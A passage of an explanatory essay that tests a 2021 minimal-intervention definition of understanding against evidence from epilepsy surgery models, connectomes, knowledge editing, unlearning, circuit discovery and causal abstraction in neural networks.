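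A more recent result is less encouraging. When a patient becomes seizure-free after surgery, it suggests that the surgeons removed the right tissue, so a good model should agree with the doctors most closely in these patients. *Cohort-amortized personalization* (2026) tested a new way of fitting the Virtual Epileptic Patient to data from 21 patients, and the estimates agreed with the doctors no better in seizure-free patients than in the others. The sample was small, and the researchers acknowledge that they built part of the method from the doctors' conclusions about the same 21 patients.

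### The EPINOV trial

Comparisons with past operations can't show whether using a model would have changed the outcome. The French trial EPINOV addresses this question. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a randomised trial with 356 participants in two groups. Doctors plan surgery with the model's analysis in one group and without it in the other. Everyone involved may know which group a patient is in.

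Viktor Jirsa, one of the model's developers, told MedicalExpo that the trial had finished recruiting and treating patients. The researchers still had to wait, because a patient counts as seizure-free only after a year without seizures. EBRAINS, a European research organisation where Jirsa is chief science officer, held a session about the trial on 9 December 2025. In its account of the session, *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, EBRAINS says it expects the evaluation phase to end by late 2026, with data analysis to follow.

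The session included two case studies but no comparison of outcomes between the groups. In one case, according to the model, removing less tissue could have stopped the patient's seizures. The 2021 definition requires this kind of prediction, but nobody can check this one because the surgeon had already removed the larger area.

The trial can show whether patients do better when their doctors see the model's analysis, but it wasn't designed to show that a resection was the smallest that would work. To show that, surgeons would have to carry out the smaller resections the model recommends and find that they succeed. They would also need evidence that even smaller ones fail, which they could hardly seek deliberately.

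### What makes these predictions hard to test?

Researchers rarely have the complete and accurate source code that the 2021 definition assumes. The worm's wiring diagram combines data from five partly mapped animals, and the original reconstruction is missing one small section of the body. Yan and colleagues found that most of their predictions held after random changes to up to 100 links, but the prediction about one neuron class, AVA, was less robust. In people with epilepsy, electrodes record from only part of the brain. The neurologist Nigel Pedersen told the EBRAINS session that surgery often fails partly for this reason, and partly because seizures differ between patients and researchers don't fully understand how the brain works.

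The available interventions are also much cruder than those in the definition. The fly researchers switched cells on or off, the worm researchers destroyed them, and surgeons remove tissue. None of them gave a neuron a new rule, such as "send half of the hotspot's signal". Even switching a cell on is imprecise, because an experimenter using light or an electrode can't easily choose an exact firing rate for every cell, and the rate can affect the prediction. When Shiu and colleagues made cells in the model fire 200 times a second instead of 50, the model wrongly predicted that five more cell types would lift the rostrum.

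Proving that a set of interventions is the smallest takes many more experiments than showing that it works. If no single cell type has the desired effect, researchers have to consider pairs. The 106 cell types in the fly experiment form 5,565 pairs, so testing each pair in ten flies would take 55,650 flies. The smallest set may also differ between animals. The model stomach circuits in an earlier section had similar rhythms but responded differently when researchers removed the same current. The fly results are reassuring, because a wiring diagram from one fly predicted the behaviour of many others.

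Another difficulty is that brains adapt. In the 2021 definition, changing one node's rule leaves the other rules unchanged. In a living brain, other neurons may change how they respond, so the effect of an intervention can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose region A sends steady background activity to region B, which produces a movement. Silencing A for a minute may stop the movement because B suddenly lacks its usual input. If a lesion destroys A permanently, B may adjust over the following weeks and the movement may return. Brief silencing and a test long after a lesion would then lead researchers to opposite conclusions about whether the movement depends on A.

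Both could be right about their own intervention. But to predict the lasting effect of surgery, a summary of the circuit would have to include how B adjusts, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Deep brain stimulation has an advantage here because doctors can change the settings or switch the device off. They can therefore make several oracle queries, in the terms of the 2021 definition, on the same patient, while a surgeon who removes tissue gets only one.

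## What do trained neural networks show?

Artificial networks are easier to experiment on than brains because researchers can read the complete source code and undo any change before trying another. Even so, Gurushankar and Grover found "no natural reason" to look for minimal interventions in these networks, since a programmer can overwrite a billion weights about as easily as one.

Developers have since had a different reason to want narrow changes. They may want to remove someone's phone number or some dangerous knowledge from a language model without changing anything else, and retraining it from scratch without the offending data would cost too much. They want to limit the effect on other behaviour, not the number of weights that change. As with the burglar alarm in an earlier section, the target can rule out edits that harm other behaviour. But the 2021 definition then compares the remaining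 edits by how many nodes they change, and a developer has little reason to care about that number unless smaller changes also do less damage or last longer.

### Following the flow of information

Grover also took part in the first test of the programme on trained networks, the fairness experiments by Venkatesh and colleagues mentioned in the previous section. They trained small networks to make biased decisions, then asked whether someone could tell which connections to weaken just by watching the network's activity.

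Venkatesh and colleagues measured information flow. If a neuron's activity always reveals whether an applicant is a man or a woman, and the two are equally common, the activity carries one bit of information about sex. If it allows no better guess than a coin toss, it carries none. To estimate the amount, they trained a separate classifier to guess an attribute such as sex from the activity. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, for example, the activity carries at least 0.53 bits.

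Examining neurons one at a time can miss information. Suppose one neuron sends a random bit and another sends the XOR of that bit and a message. The message can be recovered from the two neurons together, even though either one alone carries no information about it. The measure is therefore the largest amount of information about the message that a neuron adds to any group of neurons in its layer. Multiplying this by the size of a connection's weight gives the flow along that connection.

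Venkatesh and colleagues measured the flow of information about the correct answer (accuracy flow) and about a protected attribute, such as sex (bias flow). They then gradually weakened the parts of the network with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, a procedure they call soft pruning.

Their first networks had three inputs and three hidden neurons. In the artificial training data, two of the inputs helped predict the correct answer for only one of two groups of people, while the third was equally useful for both. Across 100 networks with different starting weights, pruning reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by about 2 points. When the researchers reversed the ratio as a check, bias went up. Networks that predicted incomes from US census data showed similar trends. In these networks, targeted pruning also gave a better trade-off than random pruning.

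The measure predicted the effect of deleting a single connection less well. The table shows the correlation between the flow on a connection and the change in the output when that connection is deleted. A negative number means that deleting connections with more flow tended to cause larger drops in the output.

| Network | Accuracy, first layer measured | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer measured | Bias, last layer |
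|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one hidden layer | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census data, one hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Handwritten digits, five hidden layers | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

The relationship almost disappeared in the digit network, which had only six neurons in each hidden layer. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that one connection rarely matters much in a network of that size. Pruning many connections together still produced a similar trade-off between bias and accuracy, but the weak relationship for single connections is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pick them out in a large model.

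They also give two counterexamples to the idea that information flow must reveal where to intervene. First, a neuron can carry a lot of information about sex but have no effect on the output, because all its outgoing weights are zero. Second, a neuron can affect the output without carrying any of the information. Suppose a neuron adds a message, which is 0 or 1, to the signal from another neuron, the gate, and sends 0 if the sum is negative. The message gets through when the gate sends 0 but not when it sends −2. Deleting the gate lets every message through, even though the gate's signal is unrelated to the message.

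So the measure can narrow down the candidates when there are too many to try. But Venkatesh and colleagues did not look for the smallest set of prunings that would reach a given level of bias, so they tested only part of what the 2021 definition requires.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. They chose where to make the change with a technique called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

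1. Run the model normally and record its activity. In one example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activity at one word in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

ROME then edits one table of weights in one layer, treating it as a memory that links subjects to facts. It adds a new link with a rank-one change, the simplest of the low-rank edits described earlier. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default because the average effects measured by tracing were largest in early layers.

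The method works well, but apparently not for the reason that led to it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J individually. Many seemed to be stored well outside the layers that such methods edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20. How strongly tracing placed a fact at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how well editing the fact there worked. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, these correlations should be positive.

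Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict across nine layers.

| Information used | Variation in success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing result | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably predicts success so well mainly because edits to the last layer fail. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, such as whether an edit also works for paraphrases and leaves similar facts unchanged. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing a fact's location ought to help. Across all their variants, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

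They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing can correctly identify the layers that store a fact without helping someone choose which layer to edit, since an edit can also work in layers that don't already store it.

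If each layer's table of weights counts as one node, an edit to any one of the eight layers where editing worked is a minimum intervention set for changing the answer. A program could therefore pick a correct layer to edit without any information about where the model stores the fact, although it would still have to supply the new weights.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found even more freedom when they tried to make a model more truthful. Their model had 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier researchers had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed signal to the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch confirmed that the same kind of signal worked much less well in 16 randomly chosen heads.

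They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of using a fixed recipe, and the difference largely disappeared. Random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as adjusting the whole model. When they tried 24 heads individually, five were each enough alone, and none of these had stood out in the original search. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited component was responsible for the behaviour. The next section discusses whether such small trained edits undermine the minimal-intervention test itself.

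### When the location does matter

Hase and colleagues judged edits by the model's answers. An edit's location seems to matter more when someone tries to recover the old answer.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two steps in how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. Some layers look up the sport when the model reads the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues expected methods such as causal tracing to favour the extraction step, because these methods measure effects on the output. Editing that step might block the usual route to the answer but leave the knowledge in place.

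To find the lookup step, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activity and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They then edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sports associated with selected athletes. Edits to the lookup layers held up better than the other edits when the researchers asked the question in a multiple-choice format, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than adjusting the entire model.

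This is good evidence against the claim that understanding a mechanism is useless for editing, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge equally well.

The disagreement arises partly because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained language models on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups, and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget people from three of the groups.

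Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how well its changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it removed the addresses from the model's answers almost completely. A simple method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915. They then trained the edited models on other people's details and asked for each removed address 200 times. The model edited by the method that was given the weights leaked the fewest addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method prevented leaks equally well.

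These models were unusual because their training guaranteed that each fact had a definite location. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. Still, the experiment shows a gap in the 2021 definition. Two edited networks can give the same answer to every prompt but differ in how easily further training restores the old answers. Both edits count as equally successful under the definition, because it describes targets only as input-output behaviour.

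### Networks that are easier to edit

The difficulty of a narrow edit also depends on how a network is organised, as with the two small stairwell lamp networks. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this with six language models of the same size, all trained on Wikipedia. During part of training, they let articles on biology change only a small group of weights. The longer they did this, the more clearly the model's internal activity for biology differed from its activity for other subjects.

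They then used three standard methods to make each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best separation lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, they still lost about three quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The special training may also have changed the models in other ways, so separation may not fully explain the difference.

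In related work in 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with almost all weights set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks were much smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Training networks like this may be a more promising way to make short summaries possible than waiting for better tools to analyse networks that nobody designed to be understood.

For existing models, *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) narrows the search for weights to change in stages, from layers to blocks to tables of weights to individual weights. Patching experiments on 128 pairs of prompts guide the choice of tables. To avoid testing every weight in those tables separately, the method estimates each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to that weight. But the user decides in advance what fraction of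 the weights may change, so the method doesn't determine the smallest number that would be enough.

### Removing gender from a classifier

An experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, may be the closest anyone has come to the 2021 test in a language model. They trained a classifier on a language model's activity to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender.

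Single neurons in such models often respond to many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that more often have one recognisable meaning, and found the features that most affected the classifier. People looked at the text that activated each feature and judged whether the feature related to the job or to something irrelevant, such as female pronouns. After the researchers removed the irrelevant features, the classifier became much better at identifying professions and much worse at identifying gender. They chose which features to remove without using biographies of male nurses or female professors.

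This resembles the 2021 test because people chose the intervention based on an account of what the parts do, rather than by trying combinations until one worked. However, Marks and colleagues had no reason to find the *smallest* set, and they removed every feature that people judged irrelevant. Removing only a few of these features might have been enough.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for checking accounts of a network's parts, which can look convincing and still be wrong. Under this standard, a simple, high-level model of a network is faithful if matching interventions on the model and the network always have matching effects.

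In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, *L* is the network and *H* is the high-level model. One translation, τ, turns states of the network into states of the model, and another, ω, does the same for interventions. The requirement for every permitted intervention *i* is

τ(Run(*Lᵢ*)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the high-level model under the translated intervention. Both must lead to the same state.

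Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model made of XNOR gates, which give 1 when their two inputs are equal. Gate *B₁* compares inputs *x₁* and *x₂*, gate *B₂* compares *x₃* and *x₄*, and gate *C* compares *B₁* with *B₂*.

The corresponding network has eight hidden neurons, and each neuron sends 0 if its result would be negative. One pair of neurons computes *x₁* − *x₂* and *x₂* − *x₁*. If the inputs are equal, both send 0, and otherwise one of them sends 1. The pair corresponds to *B₁*, which is 1 when the two neurons send the same value. Another pair corresponds to *B₂*. If *p* is the sum of the first pair and *q* the sum of the second, the output neuron computes |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*). *C* is 1 when the output is 0. (The weights of 0.99 have to be negative for the network to match the gates.)

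Suppose all four inputs are 0, so that *B₁*, *B₂* and *C* are all 1. Holding *B₁* at 0 in the high-level model changes *C* to 0. The matching intervention in the network sets the first pair of neurons to 1 and 0. The network then outputs 0.01, which also translates to *C* = 0, so the high-level model predicted the effect correctly.

A model that meets this standard predicts the effects of given interventions, as Woodward wanted explanations to do. But it may not identify the smallest intervention that produces a given effect, as the same network shows. Suppose we want the network to behave as if *B₁* were held at 0 for every input. The high-level model matches this to an intervention on both neurons in the pair, but holding only the first neuron at 1 is enough, because the sum *p* is then either 1 or 2, and *C* has the right value in every case.

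| *p* | *q* | Output | *C* | *C* if *B₁* is held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So a high-level model can be perfectly faithful and still lead to an intervention twice as large as necessary, because it leaves out how the computation is split between the two neurons. Adding this detail would make the model less simple.

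But an advantage of the high-level model is that it has only three gates, so a person can quickly see which changes are worth considering and why they would work. A program that passes the 2021 test might return the right neuron without making any of this clear.

A further difficulty is deciding which translations to allow. Philosophers have long worried that if any mapping between a physical system and a computation counts, almost everything implements almost every computation. The small XOR network from an earlier section, with its 159 perfect matches, shows that several accounts can pass even intervention tests. Geiger and colleagues think it is most useful to approach such questions by asking how well an account generalises and predicts.

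### Do researchers find the same circuit twice?

A circuit could serve as a short summary of a network if it showed which components to change. Relying on that summary would be risky if the circuit depended heavily on the examples researchers used to find it.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the examples for four tasks while keeping each task the same. One task was to remember which object is in which box, and the variants asked about different positions in the list. They found a circuit for each variant in three language models and tested each circuit on other variants. To find the circuits, they used EAP-IG, a version of which has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits.

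| How circuits for two variants of a task transferred | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each worked for the other variant | 43 |
| Only one worked for the other variant | 86 |
| Neither worked for the other variant | 7 |

In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. The model may therefore use partly different mechanisms for what people regard as one task.

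The usual way of finding circuits can also hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about boxes and looked for a single circuit. It reproduced 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the boxes, about as well as or better than circuits found separately for each task. But 15% of its connections appeared only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, so it was probably two mechanisms combined. They propose grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group.

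Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn against concluding that a model processes rare words in a special way just because its circuits for rare and common words have different connections. They identified 75 circuits in five models for the task of copying a sequence that appeared earlier, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits for one range of word frequencies generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance.

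The two studies are compatible. Rai and colleagues changed the structure or subject of the examples, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. On a similar copying task, Rai and colleagues also found that all nine pairs of circuits transferred in both directions. Researchers therefore need to test each circuit on the other's examples as well as compare lists of connections.

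Researchers also need to test only the connections they found. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even a stable circuit may be a poor guide to the smallest intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their circuits differ partly because the models have redundant routes, so a search can keep one and drop another. Suppose a model can copy a word by either of two routes. A circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but cutting that route in the full model changes nothing, because the other still works. Stopping the copying would require cutting both routes, including the one the circuit leaves out.

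## Can one pass the test without understanding, or understand without passing?

The minimal-intervention test is unreliable because people can pass it without understanding the system, or understand the system and still fail. Extra rules can prevent some of these errors, but the most obvious rule, a limit on running time, would also fail some people who know exactly how a system works.

### Passing by search

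The 2021 definition sets no limit on running time, so someone can pass the test with a program that searches for the interventions. They need a complete description of a finite network, but they don't need to understand how it works. The program contains a compressed copy of the network, a description of the targets and a routine that tests larger and larger sets of interventions on the copy. It passes if *M* is large enough to hold all three. The software that finds patches for computer chips also searches, though much more efficiently.

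The limit on oracle queries doesn't prevent a brute-force search on a simulated copy, because *Q* counts only trials on the real system. Reading *M* as a limit on working memory wouldn't help much either, because besides the copy, the search only has to store the set and input it is trying and the current state of the simulated network. Gurushankar and Grover wanted the limit on *M* to exclude brute-force approaches, such as storing the effects of all possible interventions or storing a simulation of the whole system. The search uses only the second of these.

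So *M* separates insight from search only if the summary has to be shorter than the compressed copy. A shorter summary is possible when the targets don't depend on every detail of the system. The FFT program, for example, uses only the connections to work out which outputs a single intervention can change. It would work equally well if someone replaced the network's multipliers with a million arbitrary nonzero numbers. A copy of that network would take millions of bits, but the program would be no longer than before. To write it, its author has to understand that the multipliers don't matter for these targets.

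The grid example can't show this difference, because the grid is so easy to describe. A copy needs only the value of *N*, which takes about log *N* bits, and a few lines about the links and the diagonal. The short rule and the blind search therefore both fit into about log *N* bits plus a constant, and both pass under the definition as written, even though the search can take far longer. In the 10 × 10 grid, the rule finds the route to node (7, 3) in four steps, while a search through every set of four nodes, with each node copying one of its neighbours, could involve up to a billion candidates.

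Gurushankar and Grover's alternative is to limit computation. A limit of a few thousand steps would admit the rule for the grid and exclude the search. But the test needs both limits, because without the limit on length, a stored table of answers would pass again, since looking up an answer is fast. Even with both, an agent could search for years beforehand and store the results, because only the finished program is timed. This is less of a problem if there are far more answers than the program has room for, because an agent that can fit them in only by finding a pattern has learned something about the network.

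A time limit also helps only if search is slow, and for large language models it sometimes isn't. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of a model, tested the result on a task, and repeated this up to 5,000 times. They then combined the answers of the 50 best versions by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods, although some of those methods had only one attempt at each question. Helpful random changes were extremely rare in small models but became more common as models grew.

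These edits change every weight, so they are enormous if we count the weights changed. But a random number generator can recreate each edit from its starting value, and picking one of 5,000 starting values takes only 13 bits. So a change to billions of weights can be tiny if we measure it by description length. Gan and Isola found these edits without knowing what any of the weights did.

### Changing only the output

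In one intervention from the first section, the electrician changed the lamp node's rule so that stairwell network A lights its lamp only when both switches are up. An electrician can do this without knowing how nodes 1 and 2 work, and only has to record which signals reach the lamp node.

| Switches up | Signals from nodes 1 and 2 | Lamp now | Lamp wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | off | off |
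| One | 1, 1 | on | off |
| Both | 1, 0 | off | on |

The new rule maps each pair of signals to the wanted result. This shortcut works unless two inputs send the same signals to the output node but require different outputs. In network A, it can produce eight of the 16 possible behaviours. One of these is the present behaviour. For the other seven, changing the lamp node is a minimum intervention set.

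The natural reply is to choose targets that the shortcut can't achieve. Suppose the owner wants the lamp to follow the left switch and ignore the right one. Changing the lamp node alone can't achieve this, because the node receives 1 and 1 whether only the left switch or only the right switch is up. A single intervention on node 2 is enough, making it send 1 when the left switch is up and 0 otherwise. Node 1 sends 1 if either switch is up, so both nodes then send 1 exactly when the left switch is up. To find this change, the electrician has to know what node 1 computes and how the lamp node combines the signals.

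But somebody has to choose *H*, the collection of targets, and people who want to show that they understand a system have a reason to choose easy ones. The definition makes *H* part of the claim, so anyone can see which targets they chose, but not necessarily which of them are easy. To find that out, an independent examiner would have to study the network too. For each target, the examiner could look for two inputs that send the same signals to the output node but need different outputs, which would prove that the shortcut fails.

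Drawing target behaviours at random would be impartial but not very useful, because a program that always answered "no solution" would almost always be right. A system with ten on-off inputs and one on-off output has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible behaviours, and a few interventions on a small network can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

Experiments on language models show how much the output shortcut can achieve. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to improve a model's answers to maths problems. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activity at one layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It mainly made answers more likely to begin with "To". Just adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage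 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and closed much less of the gap.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested whether Gan and Isola's method needs to change any weights. They left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bonus or penalty to the final score of every word or word fragment the model could produce. Then they selected the best versions and let them vote, as before. On a set of maths problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7%. The output method scored higher in 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks, but most of the differences were within the noise. On a chemistry task, it scored higher by guessing the most common answer more often.

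A vote among 50 versions is not a single intervention, so this method would not pass the 2021 test. But it shows that a target such as "get 80% of these problems right" is a poor choice for *H*, because someone can reach it without looking inside the model.

### Finding the edit by training

Training is a more efficient way to find small edits, and it doesn't require understanding either. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how few numbers they would have to train to make a language model better at maths. They changed each of the model's tables of weights, *W*, as follows:

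*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *vᵤPᵤ*)*V*ᵀ

Here *U*, Σ and *V* describe the two strongest patterns in the table, and each *P* is a fixed random matrix that mixes them. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *vᵤ*, and many tables share them.

Researchers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers (26 bytes). They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions instead raised the score to only 83%. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different set-up, the same model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% afterwards. Part of the first gain may therefore have come from adapting to the way the test was presented.

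Although the edit involves only 13 numbers, it changes seven tables in every layer because the tables share those numbers. If each table is a node, the edit is about as large an intervention as retraining the whole model. Wang and Veitch's experiment from the previous section is a better example for the training objection, because some edits to a single attention head were enough to make a model more truthful. If a head is a node, each of those edits is a minimum intervention set, and the researchers found them by training.

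The person training the model doesn't even have to calculate how a small change to each number would affect the results. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same kind of shared numbers by trial and error. Its method tries a set of values, counts how many problems the altered model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the scores so far to choose the next values. With up to four numbers, it matched or beat reinforcement learning while using about 30% as much computation.

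Each of these trials is like an oracle query that returns a score instead of yes or no. A small *Q* would stop a program that had to run new trials for each target, but the agent can run them in advance and store the results. If a million targets each had a 26-byte edit, a table of all the edits would take up 26 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the model's 7.6 billion weights. The table would be a short summary by comparison, but its author might not know how the model does any of the tasks.

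One reply is that training can show that an edit works, but usually can't show that every smaller edit fails. A failed training run also doesn't justify answering "no solution", because a better method might succeed. This reply doesn't apply when a single intervention is enough, because the only smaller set of interventions is the empty set.

Another reply is that small edits are enough because the original model already computes most of what the task requires. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one vector for each layer and added it unchanged for every input, so any difference between the answers to two inputs must come from the original model. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method whose edits can vary with the input, reached 74.5%, and in one of the models it trained over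 200 times as many parameters.

Reinforcement learning also seems to draw on existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the model from before training solved all 29 at least once. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model may already have had the knowledge and only needed a different style, such as longer answers.

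Turning a radio to another station also takes a small movement and no knowledge of electronics, because the radio is already built to receive it. This is a reason to test understanding with targets the system isn't already prepared for, but such targets may make training less convenient without making understanding necessary. When Gröger and colleagues taught models an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, a trained vector did as well as LoRA on both.

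It can still matter which parameters one trains. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports that training randomly chosen parameters hardly affected a model's predictions, even when those parameters changed about as much as in other runs. Training parameters selected by a calculated score had a much larger effect, but anyone can compute that score without knowing what a parameter does.

Trained edits can also lead to understanding. Sinii and colleagues trained their last-layer vector and then found that it mostly promotes the word "To". The edit worked equally well before they knew this.

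### Knowing every step of a hash function

A hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, splits the message into blocks and mixes each block in 64 rounds of simple operations, such as adding numbers and rotating their bits, to produce a 256-bit fingerprint. Its specification is public, and a programmer can learn every step in an afternoon.

If a network computes SHA-256 for messages of exactly 256 bits, one possible target is that it never outputs a given fingerprint *y*. If no such message has the fingerprint *y*, the network already meets the target, so the right answer is the empty set. If some message does, one intervention is enough, such as fixing the first output bit to the opposite of *y*'s first bit. The programmer can therefore always name an edit that works, but may not be able to tell whether any edit is needed.

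If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 63% of all possible fingerprints occur. To prove that a particular *y* is not among them, the programmer might have to try all 2²⁵⁶ messages, a number with 78 digits.

Deciding whether a network ever gives a particular output is NP-complete in general, but nobody has proved that it is hard for SHA-256. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't prove it, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Cryptographers believe the problem is infeasible because attempts to solve it have failed, but a new attack could succeed.

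The programmer passes the test as the 2021 definition states it, but only by submitting a short program that tries every message. Someone who copied the specification without understanding it could submit the same program. If we add a time limit to exclude such searches, both fail. A single query to an oracle would determine whether the unaltered network already meets the target, but building that oracle would require a way to solve the same problem.

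A defender of the test can accept this result and say that the programmer understands each step but not what the steps do together. This view fits Feynman's benchmark, which is whether someone can say something about the result without working it out, because designers of hash functions try to make sure that nobody can. Still, the programmer can answer many other questions about interventions, such as how to reverse the last bit of every fingerprint. It seems more accurate to say that the programmer has reverse-engineered the network for some choices of *H* and not for others, which the definition allows.

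### Stars and algorithms

Astronomers understand a lot about stars but can't alter them. This counts against the general idea that understanding something means being able to fix it, though it isn't a direct counterexample to the 2021 definition, which covers only computational systems.

The usual answer is that a person only has to name the right intervention, not carry it out. Woodward's theory of explanation likewise allows interventions that no human could perform. An astronomer can say that a star with twice the Sun's mass would shine roughly ten times as brightly and run out of fuel several times sooner. Astronomers can check such claims by comparing existing stars of different masses.

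This keeps the link between understanding and intervention, but not the requirement that the intervention be the smallest. To make the Sun 10% brighter, one could add about 3% to its mass, or change its chemical composition. Neither is obviously the smaller change, because a star has no nodes, so one can't measure a change by counting the nodes whose rules it replaces. Astronomers can do something closer to predicting the effect of a given change, as Woodward requires, than to finding the smallest one.

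Someone may also understand an algorithm without knowing how a particular machine carries it out. For systems A and B in the second section, a person who knows only the algorithm can't tell whether changing XOR to OR will take one intervention or two, because that depends on whether the machine computes *a* XOR *b* once or twice. Sun and Toneva (2026) treat what such systems have in common as worth studying on its own. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents their method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying it.

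Gurushankar and Grover could reply that this person understands the algorithm but not the machine. They accept that explanations in AI often don't need to cover the physical implementation, but they focus on implementation because treatments for the brain depend on it. The reply is fair, but it means that failing the test shows a lack of understanding only at the level of detail the examiner chose for the nodes.

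### Ability, intelligibility and explanatory virtues

Wilkenfeld's earlier account of understanding fits these cases better. It requires only a mental representation that a person can manipulate in useful ways, and what counts as useful depends on the context. The astronomer qualifies by imagining a heavier Sun. The person who knows only the algorithm may qualify in a classroom but not in a repair shop. The account is hard to use as a test because two examiners with different contexts in mind could reach opposite verdicts. A blind search also manipulates a representation, so excluding it would require a further condition, such as the compression that Wilkenfeld later required.

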